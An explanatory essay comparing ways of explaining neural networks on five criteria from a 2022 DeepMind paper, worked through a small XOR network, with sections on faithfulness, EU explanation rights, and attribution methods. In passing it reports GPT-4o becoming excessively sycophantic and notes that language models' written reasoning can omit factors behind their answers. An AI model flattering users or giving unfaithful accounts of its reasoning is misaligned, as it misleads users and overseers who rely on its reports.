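# Four common ways of explaining neural networks, compared on five criteria

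## What is being compared, and the five criteria

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers it learned in training, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Neural networks recognise images, play board games and produce text. Explaining one means describing what it does, and why, in terms a person already understands. Researchers do this in several ways, each with its own drawbacks. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, compares the usual ways on five criteria: whether each is grounded, flexible, minimally interfering, scalable and faithful. These terms have fairly exact meanings, which are easiest to see in a very small network.

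### A network to work by hand

A neural network is built from units. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) explains that a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and one further number (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Perhaps the most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−1) = 0. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Any layer between the network's inputs and its final output is a hidden layer, and its units are hidden units. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

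The example network has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It has three hidden units and one output, y:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
h3 = ReLU(x3)
y  = h1 - 2*h2 + 0*h3
```

The bias of h2 is −1, so h2 stays at 0 unless x1 and x2 are both on. The weights from the hidden units to the output are 1, −2 and 0. The network has eight possible inputs, so its whole behaviour fits in a table.

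| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on. A staircase light with a switch at each end works the same way. This function is XOR, short for "exclusive or". The third input never matters because h3 copies x3, and the output multiplies h3 by 0.

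Apart from those involving x3 and h3, these are the weights that Jurafsky and Martin print for XOR. The network needs a hidden layer because a perceptron, an early kind of single-unit network, cannot compute XOR. A perceptron can only separate inputs with one straight line, and no straight line puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side with (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. The hidden layer gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same values, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so that one straight line can then separate the two groups.

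An intervention means setting an internal value by hand, running the rest of the computation, and observing the effect on the output. For the input (1, 1, 1), h1 = 2, h2 = 1, h3 = 1 and y = 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. Setting h2 to 0 changes the output to 2 − 0 + 0 = 2, while setting h3 to 0 leaves it at 0. Both units originally had an activation of 1, so the activations alone could not have shown which of the two mattered. In this small network the answer is also obvious from the output weights, but it wouldn't be in a network with billions of weights and many layers.

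### Why the full list of numbers is not an answer

Suppose someone asks why the network output 0 for (1, 1, 1). The answer "because 2 − 2 × 1 = 0" is true and complete, but it would satisfy hardly anyone. The person wanted to hear "because x1 and x2 were both on". Giving that answer requires noticing that h2 rises above 0 only when both are on, which is easy to see in a table of eight rows.

Nobody can explain how a neural network of practical size works just by looking at it. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that researchers have every weight and elementary operation of a trained network, and can inspect any activation they like. In that sense they have a complete description, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. The code that defines and trains the same network can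 be less than a hundred lines long, and people understand it well enough to teach it.

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the trouble to compactness. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short description of good play in Go. Image classifiers seem to be closer to Go. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a person can't read the shrunken networks either. The example network is closer to tic-tac-toe, since one sentence describes everything it does. This makes it an easy test, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on other networks, while success is only weak evidence that the method will work on harder ones.

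The compactness argument is a conjecture, and its proponents allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language that describes trained networks briefly. Six years later, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made much the same general complaint in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that looking inside an AI system shows "vast matrices of billions of numbers" and that developers do not know precisely why a system chooses certain words over others. He was hopeful about recent progress. He also noted that opacity keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions.

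### The 2022 comparison

Roy and colleagues write that explaining AI systems is an important problem that, "in practice, is generally avoided". They attribute this to explanation methods that often reduce the network's performance, do not scale, or produce explanations that are not useful or credible. In their account, some explanation systems restrict or damage the network, while others leave it unchanged but produce explanations that nobody has good reason to trust.

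They don't say how many developers avoid these methods, and the evidence from interviews is mixed. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, a study of 14 practitioners at 11 companies, found frequent use of SHAP and LIME, two tools that score each input by its contribution to a prediction. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed practitioners and academics who work on language processing and found low satisfaction with current methods. These results are consistent with people using the available tools despite being dissatisfied with them. But fourteen interviews can't show how common this is, and the 2022 claim was specifically about deep learning (the training of networks with many layers).

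The approaches in the comparison are these:

- Doing nothing means taking the network's own internal values at face value as the account of its behaviour.
- Attribution scores input features or training examples by how much each contributed to an output, and in the 2022 grouping it also takes in the search for inputs that most excite a given output.
- Building structure in means forcing some of the network's intermediate computations into a readable form, for instance a layer of quantities with human names through which every prediction must pass.
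- Fine-grained reverse-engineering, or mechanistic interpretability, lets the network train undisturbed and then dissects it to find out which parts do what.
- A decoder is a separately trained map from the network's internal states to something readable, such as a label or a sentence.

Roy and colleagues add their own proposal to these, a self-model, which is a readable description of its own state that a system learns both to produce and to use. The comparison is therefore meant to show a gap that the new method fills. Its judgments of the four older approaches rest on argument and citation, and later evidence could overturn them, since the paper's experiments cover only decoders and the self-model.

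### The five criteria

The 2022 paper treats an explanation as the product of an explanatory model, meaning any mechanism that translates between a network's internal representations or computations and some other form. The network whose behaviour needs explaining is the base system. Roy and colleagues say explicitly that their criteria apply to the method that generates explanations, and much less to the qualities of a good explanation. Two of the five criteria would make no sense for a single sentence, which needs no training and doesn't grow with the network. A method can therefore do well on all five and still produce an explanation that is too long, or true but irrelevant. Other works set criteria for explanations themselves, such as faithfulness, legibility and coverage in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

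For faithfulness the 2022 paper supplies a way of measuring. For the other four it gives only definitions, but each definition suggests a test.

A method is **grounded** when its explanations use terms whose meaning the user already knows. The test is whether a user can say what each term in an explanation refers to. "h2 is at 1" fails with anyone who has not seen the definition of h2, while "x1 and x2 are both on" passes if the user knows what x1 and x2 stand for. Grounding a method may require collecting additional data that tie internal states to words. A grounded explanation can still be wrong. At (1, 1, 1), a user would understand every word of "the output is 0 because x3 is on", but although x3 is on and the output is 0, the first is not the reason for the second.

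**Flexible** means that the method can produce explanations in many forms, such as classes, graphs or sentences, and ideally that it works for any inputs, outputs and architecture of the base system. The test is whether a different form of explanation or a different network would require a new method.

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe that people differ in what they want to know and in how much they can take in. They cite reports of one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently went through 29,050. They also want explanations to be free to use different terms from the network's own, so that a network that computes with word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) can still be explained in words. Their own method, LIME, does well by that standard. It fits a simple model, such as a linear model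 or a decision tree, to the network's behaviour near one input, and it needs no access to the network's internals.

Roy and colleagues nevertheless deny that attribution methods, including LIME, are flexible, because the user always gets the same kind of explanation, for instance one in terms of the inputs. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because flexibility in the 2016 paper mainly means freedom to choose which network to explain and in how much detail, while in the 2022 paper it mainly means freedom to choose the kind of explanation. Whether a method counts as flexible can depend on which of these freedoms the user needs.

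A **minimally interfering** method changes the training, running and performance of the base system as little as possible. Three measurements test this by comparing the network with and without the method: the loss in accuracy, the extra computation in training, and the extra running time. For example, suppose a designer makes the example network easier to read by allowing it only one hidden quantity, the number of inputs among x1 and x2 that are on, and a straight-line function from that number to the output. Every part of this network has a plain meaning, but the output has to be 0, 1 and 0 for counts of 0, 1 and 2. No straight line does that, so the network gets at most six of the eight inputs right. Roy and colleagues include this criterion because developers are very unlikely to adopt anything that disrupts performance. A post-hoc method does not reduce accuracy, because it is applied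 after training and does not alter the network.

A method is **scalable** if, once someone has found it, applying it to a network of any size is straightforward. The test is how the human hours and the computation grow with the network, and the two can grow at very different rates. Tabulating every input, as above, takes no insight, but the table doubles in length with each new on-off input and passes a billion rows at thirty inputs. Naming hidden units by hand takes little computation but a lot of labour. At ten minutes a unit, the example network takes half an hour, and a network with a million hidden units takes about 83 working years. *Focus-LIME* (2026) treats the cost of generating explanations as critical for large language models, since querying such a model is expensive and methods like LIME query it repeatedly.

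Last, a method is **faithful** when it is accurate about what the base system does and why. Roy and colleagues call this possibly the hardest criterion to meet. Their gold standard is a causal model of the system, which people can test by checking whether interventions have the effects it predicts. The explanation "The output is 0 because x3 is on" fails this test at (1, 1, 1), because switching x3 off doesn't change the output. Setting h2 to 0 does raise the output, so "h2 holds the output down when x1 and x2 are both on" passes.

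### Correlational and causal faithfulness

An explanation can match behaviour even if it is unrelated to what produces that behaviour. Roy and colleagues therefore define two measures. Correlational faithfulness is how closely the explanation's report matches behaviour when nobody changes anything. Causal faithfulness is how closely the change in behaviour matches the explanation's prediction when somebody changes the reported value.

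Suppose the example network has a small display that reads h1 and h2 and shows either "exactly one on" or "not exactly one on". The display matches y for all eight inputs, so its correlational faithfulness is perfect. But if we overwrite the display at (1, 1, 1) to show "exactly one on", the output stays at 0. The display has no causal faithfulness because nothing in the network reads it.

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers measured both on a simulated agent that had to find a duck with a particular tag in one of four rooms. The agent also reported where each tag was. For correlational faithfulness, they checked how well the report matched the room the agent visited next. For causal faithfulness, they overwrote the report with a randomly chosen room at the start of a trial and counted how often the agent went to that room. They consider causal faithfulness much stronger because it lets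 a user check that a running system acts on what it reports, which they think is especially valuable in conditions unlike those of training.

The weaker measure has another limit when two networks behave alike. Suppose a second network has two hidden units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), and outputs their sum. It produces the same y as the example network for every input, but it has no unit that responds when both inputs are on. At (1, 1, 1) both its hidden units are at 0, so setting either of them to 0 doesn't change the output. The explanation "The network detects that both are on and cancels the output" is therefore true of the example network but false of the second. An intervention on the hidden units distinguishes the two networks, which no comparison of inputs with outputs can do.

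This matters because many tests rely on behaviour alone. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) surveys how researchers evaluate faithfulness in language processing and finds that many of the tests assume, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The rival network is a counterexample. One behavioural test is forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the output. Someone who knows that y is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on can predict either network's output perfectly without knowing anything about how either network works.

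Asking people whether an explanation looks right is an even worse test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. They argue that readers cannot judge faithfulness directly, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, even though the highlighting has no connection with how the system reached them. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when the stakes are high. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with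 a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation.

Interventions are the better test, but their results still have to be compared with what each explanation implies. At (1, 1, 1), setting h2 to 0 gave an output of 2. Someone who had explained h2 as "the signal that both inputs are on" might have expected 1, the output when only one of them is on. Someone who had explained the output as h1 − 2·h2 would have expected exactly 2, and someone who had said only that h2 holds the output down would have expected a rise of any size. The result therefore counts against the first explanation and in favour of the other two. However, the intervention also put the network in an unusual state, since no input ever produces h1 = 2 together with h2 = 0.

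*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to address both problems in its definition of a faithful attribution. Its agreement condition requires the scores to predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. There is also a validity condition. When an intervention masks part of the input, this condition requires that the model was trained with masked inputs, so that the test does not measure the model's response to a wholly unfamiliar kind of input.

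Even with these choices stated, reasonable tests can conflict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined three published measures for explanations that score or select inputs. The first checks whether the scores predict how the output shifts under small changes to the input, the second whether the selected inputs alone are enough to sustain the prediction, and the third whether deleting the selected inputs destroys it. They show that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace such conflicts to choices about which comparisons to run, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. These conflicts are not ordinary errors, because a general requirement of accuracy does not determine the choices, which have to be made, as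 far as possible, according to how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice in which an American lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit, where the law and the purpose of the notice justify some of the choices but leave others unresolved.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere, and a researcher who looks for a counterexample to a method will nearly always find one. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring the degree of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input. A method might then count as faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

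## Leaving the network unexplained

The easiest way to explain a neural network is to add nothing to it. Roy and colleagues count this as an approach because they regard it as standard practice in deep learning. The network serves as its own explanatory model, so anyone who wants to know what it will do has to run it.

In the 2022 verdict, leaving the network unexplained meets three of the five criteria. It is minimally interfering because nobody changes anything, and it scales as well as deep learning. It is faithful because the internal values cause the output. But it is not at all grounded or flexible, since the internal values have no meaning that a user already knows and come in only one form.

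### Sixteen numbers

For the example network, the do-nothing explanation consists of 16 numbers. Each of the three hidden units has three weights and a bias, and so does the output.

```
h1:   1    1    0    bias  0
h2:   1    1    0    bias -1
h3:   0    0    1    bias  0
y:    1   -2    0    bias  0
```

The weights in the rows for the hidden units apply to x1, x2 and x3, and those in the row for y apply to h1, h2 and h3. With these numbers and the rule for computing a unit, a reader can predict the output for all eight inputs and the result of every intervention, including the earlier ones on h2 and h3. No explanation could be more faithful. But the numbers don't include the description "exactly one of the two is on". Readers have to produce that explanation themselves, by filling in the eight-row table and noticing the pattern.

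The individual numbers don't even have a fixed meaning. Suppose we double h1's input weights and halve its output weight from 1 to 0.5. The network still gives the same output for every input, but h1 is now 2 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on, and 4 when both are. Someone who had learned to read "h1 = 2" as "both are on" would now be wrong. Some researchers claim that single neurons in large networks are readable as they stand, and if that were common, the verdict on grounding would be too harsh.

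The verdict on faithfulness also needs a small correction, because only the activations and the weights together are faithful. The stated reason for the verdict is that the internal values cause the output, but h3 has no effect on y, and the activations alone do not show this. For a large network, nobody can take in all the activations and weights. Computing one output of the example network by hand takes 12 multiplications. At one multiplication a second, a network that uses each of a billion weights once would take a person almost 32 years per input.

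Faithfulness alone is therefore easy to achieve. Every network is already a perfectly faithful model of itself, so a method that offers only faithfulness is no better than doing nothing. The other criteria are just as easy to meet if faithfulness doesn't matter. A program that attached the sentence "The network weighed all three inputs" to every output would be readable, interfere with nothing and work at any size, but it would be useless. A method has to meet all the criteria together. Roy and colleagues use similar reasoning to conclude that a network needs a separate model of itself. They argue that the internals are neither grounded nor flexible, and that restructuring them would interfere with the network.

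### Testing instead of explaining

People rely on many things they can't explain, provided that these have a good record, and they can treat a neural network the same way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Similarly, a hospital that wants a network to read X-rays should ask for a trial that compares its readings with confirmed diagnoses, and doesn't need an account of its hidden units. A trial also avoids the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which worried Jacovi and Goldberg.

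Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher, replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to people who doubt that explaining networks is possible or worthwhile. One doubt is that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until they are useless. Potts answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists still try to understand those. This is only partly convincing. Biologists struggle partly because they can't measure everything in an organism. Researchers can measure everything in a network, but Lillicrap and Kording complained that complete measurements still did not give them a short description. Potts also acknowledges that current approaches may not deliver the insights people need.

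Another objection is that AI is engineering, where results matter more than understanding, and that at this early stage it takes less effort to gather evidence in a messy way than to look for theories. Potts compares this to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. He adds that analysis has already improved networks. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus developed a new attribution method and used it to find an image classifier that was among the best of its time. This is a good answer to a developer who thinks understanding is useless, but it is less convincing to the hospital, which isn't trying to build a better network and only needs to know whether the one it bought works.

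On safety, Potts concedes a great deal. His example is OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which at one point became extremely sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with its users far too much. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit or a set of weights responsible. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would pay for a massive amount of adversarial testing, in which teams of people and AI systems try to expose weaknesses, and would rely on those teams for his main risk assessments in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and conditions become more adversarial.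 The concession carries more weight because it comes from someone in the field, but it rests largely on one case and dates from August 2025.

Testing can give a useful bound on a network's failure rate without any knowledge of its internals. Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random and the network gets every one right. A network that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 correct answers in a row support a failure rate below one in a thousand. The tester needs to know the right answers, and the bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

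A faulty copy of the example network shows why that last condition matters. In the copy, the output weight of h2 is 0 instead of −2, so the output is simply h1. The copy is right for six of the eight inputs, but when x1 and x2 are both on, it gives 2 instead of 0. If both are on in only one case in 10,000 where the tester works, 3,000 random tests will miss the fault about three times in four. The tester will then conclude that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, which is correct for that setting. But if the copy is later used where both inputs are on half the time, it will fail half the time. Comparing the copy's 16 numbers with those of the sound network would reveal the fault, but for a large network nobody knows what the correct numbers would be.

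Testing a network on every possible input would reveal all its failures, but even a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, can take about 10^236 forms. Adversarial testing finds more failures than random testing because the testers search for them. Attackers also search for failures, and they can use a single bad input repeatedly, so a low failure rate on random inputs offers little protection. Failure rates also don't explain why the network rejected a particular person's application.

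### Networks that write out their reasoning

Leaving the network unexplained failed on grounding in 2022 because an unmodified network produced only numbers. Many language models now write out intermediate steps in ordinary words before they answer. Getting this text doesn't require attaching a decoder or altering the network for the sake of an explanation. The text looks grounded, and it is fairly flexible, since a user can ask for a list or a shorter version. Writing the steps takes extra computation, but developers have a separate reason to accept that, because the steps often improve the answers.

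The 2022 argument for faithfulness was about internal values. It does not apply to the text a network produces, which is part of the network's output and so also needs explaining. If this text were also faithful, doing nothing would meet all five criteria and there would be little need for the other methods.

The written steps can affect the answer, unlike the display attached to the example network, which nothing in the network read. A language model produces its text piece by piece and computes each piece from all the text before it, including its own earlier words. But that text also includes the question, and the model may be able to compute the answer from the question without using the steps.

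Suppose the example network writes a note, either "exactly one on" or "not exactly one on", before it gives its output. It might compute the output from the note or directly from x1 and x2. Both designs produce the same notes and outputs for all eight inputs, so we can tell them apart only by overwriting the note and checking whether the output changes.

Roy and colleagues ran into this problem with their duck-finding agent. When they only fed the agent's report back to it as an input, the report was not measurably more causally faithful than one that was not fed back. They had expected difficulty because the agent's memory already held most or all of what the report contained, so the agent did not need the report. To fix this, they trained the agent to depend on its reports. A language model solving a long problem, by contrast, may be unable to reach the answer without its written steps.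 The duck experiment is therefore a reason for caution about written reasoning, but it does not prove that such reasoning has no effect on the answer.

Researchers have found that language models sometimes reach an answer partly for reasons that their written reasoning leaves out. A reader can still find a wrong sum or a misread question in the text, but can't rule out a factor just because the text doesn't mention it. People often want to know whether a particular factor played a part, for instance when they suspect that a system has treated applicants differently because of their sex or age.

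### Legal duties to explain

A company can choose to test its network and explain nothing only if nobody has a right to an explanation, and people in the European Union sometimes have that right. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the leading case, C-203/22. A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the Court of Justice what the firm must provide.

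According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Administrative Court of Vienna thought the customer should receive at least the data that the firm had processed and the mathematical formula behind her score, among other things. The Court of Justice held that a formula is not enough by itself. *Why Algorithmic Transparency Matters* (2025) quotes the key paragraph, in which the Court rejects both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" and a detailed description of every step in the decision, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

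This comes close to a legal ruling on leaving a network unexplained. The 16 numbers of the example network are a formula, and "2 − 2 × 1 = 0" describes the final step. Both are accurate, but neither would count as an explanation by the Court's standard.

The Court of Justice of the European Union requires instead that the organisation describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. If the input (1, 1, 1) were an application and the output 0 a refusal, such an answer might read: "The result depended on x1 and x2. If either had been off, the output would have been 1. Switching x3 off would have made no difference." Anyone able to run the network can obtain these facts by testing three more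 inputs, without changing the network. The judgment therefore rules out handing over the network as its own explanation, but it does not forbid leaving the network unchanged and explaining its behaviour from its inputs and outputs.

Such an answer would be equally true of the rival network from the previous section, which computes the same function by a different method. The words "actually applied" suggest that the method matters. But the explanation is meant to let people understand and challenge the decision, and an applicant could challenge it on the same grounds whichever network had produced it.

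An organisation also cannot withhold information just by claiming that its formula is a trade secret. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Member states may not make a rule that denies access whenever trade secrets are at stake.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that makes a decision about them based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already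 provide it, so the GDPR comes first.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the standard from the Austrian case also applies to Article 86, since both concern a right to explanation and use the word "meaningful". BEUC is an advocate, but its reading is reasonable. Even so, a lender might try to satisfy Article 86 by stating that a score decided the matter and that low income was the main reason, without describing how the network arrived at the score. BEUC wants official guidelines because it fears that the right could become a formality.

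Article 86 may also have little practical effect before 2 December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the AI Act generally applies, and none of the exceptions covers Article 86, so the right is formally already in force. However, the right depends on which systems count as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending law has postponed the rules that determine this, along with the other rules on high-risk systems of the relevant kind, until the December 2027 date.

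Older systems may be exempt even after that date. The amending law, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Read literally, the law would let a private lender put a credit-scoring network into service in November 2027, leave its design alone, and not owe applicants an explanation under Article 86. The lender would still owe them one under the GDPR if the decisions were automated.

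## Computing an attribution

The three extra runs that explained the refused application were a form of attribution. In the 2022 comparison, the term covers scoring the features of an input, scoring the network's training examples, and finding the input that activates an output most strongly. Roy and colleagues judge these approaches minimally interfering and, because a computer can do them without human labour, generally scalable. They add that tests have shown some methods to be unfaithful, and that methods explicitly designed to be faithful, such as LIME, take a lot of computation to scale and describe the network only near one input. The computation required varies enormously, from one pass through the network to more runs than anyone could carry out.

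### Occlusion and gradients

Occlusion replaces one input with a reference value, usually 0, and runs the network again. The score is the original output minus the new one. With f for the network, the scores at (1, 1, 1) are:

```
x1:  f(1,1,1) - f(0,1,1)  =  0 - 1  =  -1
x2:  f(1,1,1) - f(1,0,1)  =  0 - 1  =  -1
x3:  f(1,1,1) - f(1,1,0)  =  0 - 0  =   0
```

A negative score means that the input holds the output down.

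Gradient times input measures slopes instead of removing anything. The gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Software computes all these rates together in a backward pass, which works back from the output through the layers. The score of an input is its value multiplied by its slope:

```
score of xi  =  xi * df/dxi
```

At (1, 1, 1), all three hidden units are above 0, so each passes small changes on in full. Raising x1 a little raises h1 and h2 equally, so the output's slope for x1 is 1 − 2 = −1. The slope for x2 is also −1. Raising x3 raises only h3, which the output multiplies by 0, so the slope for x3 is 0. Every input is 1, so the scores equal the slopes, (−1, −1, 0).

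The two methods agree here because the slope stays at −1 as x1 goes from 1 to 0. They can disagree badly when a function flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, setting the input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives a score of 1. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input gives a score of 0, even though x is the function's only input.

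A user can misread even a correct score. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model with two inputs and no hidden layer. The first input is a quantity of interest plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone, so the model recovers the quantity by subtracting the second input from the first. If the quantity is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, the weights are 1 and −1, and gradient times input gives 4 and −3. These scores are each input's exact contribution to the output, but a user who took them to show where the information about the quantity lies would be wrong, because the second input contains none. Kindermans and colleagues prefer to score only the informative part of the input, which gives 1 and 0, but separating that part from the noise requires data.

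### Integrated gradients

To deal with flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues average the slope over a whole path. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of anything interesting, and the method follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

```
score of xi  =  (xi - baseline value of xi) * (average of df/dxi along the line)
```

From the baseline (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the points on the line are (a, a, a), with a running from 0 to 1. For x1 the calculation is:

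```
a below 1/2:   only h1 rises with x1       slope = 1
a above 1/2:   h1 and h2 rise with x1      slope = 1 - 2 = -1
average slope  =  1/2 * 1 + 1/2 * (-1)  =  0
score of x1    =  (1 - 0) * 0           =  0
```

The calculation for x2 is the same, and x3 has a slope of 0 throughout, so the scores are (0, 0, 0).

With the baseline (1, 0, 0), x1 is already 1, so its change and its score are both 0. As x2 goes from 0 to 1, the sum x1 + x2 goes from 1 to 2. The slope is −1 throughout that range, so x2's score is −1. The scores are (0, −1, 0). The same reasoning with the baseline (0, 1, 0) gives (−1, 0, 0).

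All three answers are correct by the method's definition, because each baseline sets a different comparison. The scores must add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The output is 0 at both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so the scores add up to 0. With (1, 0, 0) as the baseline, where the output is 1, the scores must add up to -1, and x2 receives all of it because it is the only input that changed and had any effect.

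In practice, software adds up gradients at points along the line. With a baseline of zeros and a single point at the end of the line, the result is gradient times input, which is −1 for x1. Three evenly spaced points give −1/3, and 101 points give about −0.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the right total and using more points if they don't.

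"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black picture for images, or a list of zeros in place of each word's embedding for text. The zeros match no real word, but they seem to work. With a black baseline, a black pixel in the actual image always scores 0 because it is the same as the baseline, even if the network recognised a black cat by its colour.

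The method has been useful despite this. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question needs. The scores identified sensible cues, such as "how many" for a numeric answer, but also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

Integrated gradients also has a property called implementation invariance, which means that two networks always get the same scores if they give the same output for every possible input. The example network and its rival, which outputs ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), agree on all eight on-off inputs, so occlusion gives them the same scores. But at (0.5, 0.5, 0) the example network outputs 1 and the rival outputs 0. Gradient-based methods depend on how the networks behave at such in-between inputs, so they can give the two networks different scores, even though every input is either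 fully on or fully off in use.

### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To score an input to the network, we start with all inputs at baseline values and switch them to their actual values one at a time. We record how much the output changes when we switch the input being scored, and average this change over every possible order.

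Three inputs have six orders. In three of them x1 comes before x2, and switching x1 on raises the output from 0 to 1. In the other three x2 is already on, and switching x1 on lowers the output from 1 to 0. The score of x1 is therefore

```
(1 + 1 + 1 - 1 - 1 - 1) / 6  =  0
```

x2 also scores 0 by symmetry, and x3 scores 0 because it never changes anything. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recount, Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule has four attractive properties together. The scores add up to the total change, interchangeable inputs get equal scores, an input that never matters gets 0, and if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

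Shapley values match integrated gradients in this network, but they don't always. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values attribute one half to each input, because changing either one alone from its baseline value leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

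Computing exact Shapley values for n inputs takes 2^n runs of the network, one for each combination of present and absent inputs. That is 8 runs for the example network and about 1.07 billion for a network with 30 inputs. Sampling some of the orders takes less computation but gives only an estimate. Any single order would give x1 a score of 1 or −1, while the true value is 0. An average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.1, and halving that error takes four times as many orders.

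The user also has to decide what value an absent input takes. Instead of setting it to 0, we could draw its value from data and average the results. If all eight possible inputs of the example network are equally common, this means averaging the scores over eight baselines, which gives (−1/4, −1/4, 0). These scores do separate x1 and x2 from x3. But when inputs are correlated, averaging can combine values that never occur together. We could instead draw absent values only from cases that match the inputs that are present, but researchers disagree about which method is better. Sarpong and Commey report that some think this alternative confuses association with causation, while others object to testing a model on impossible inputs.

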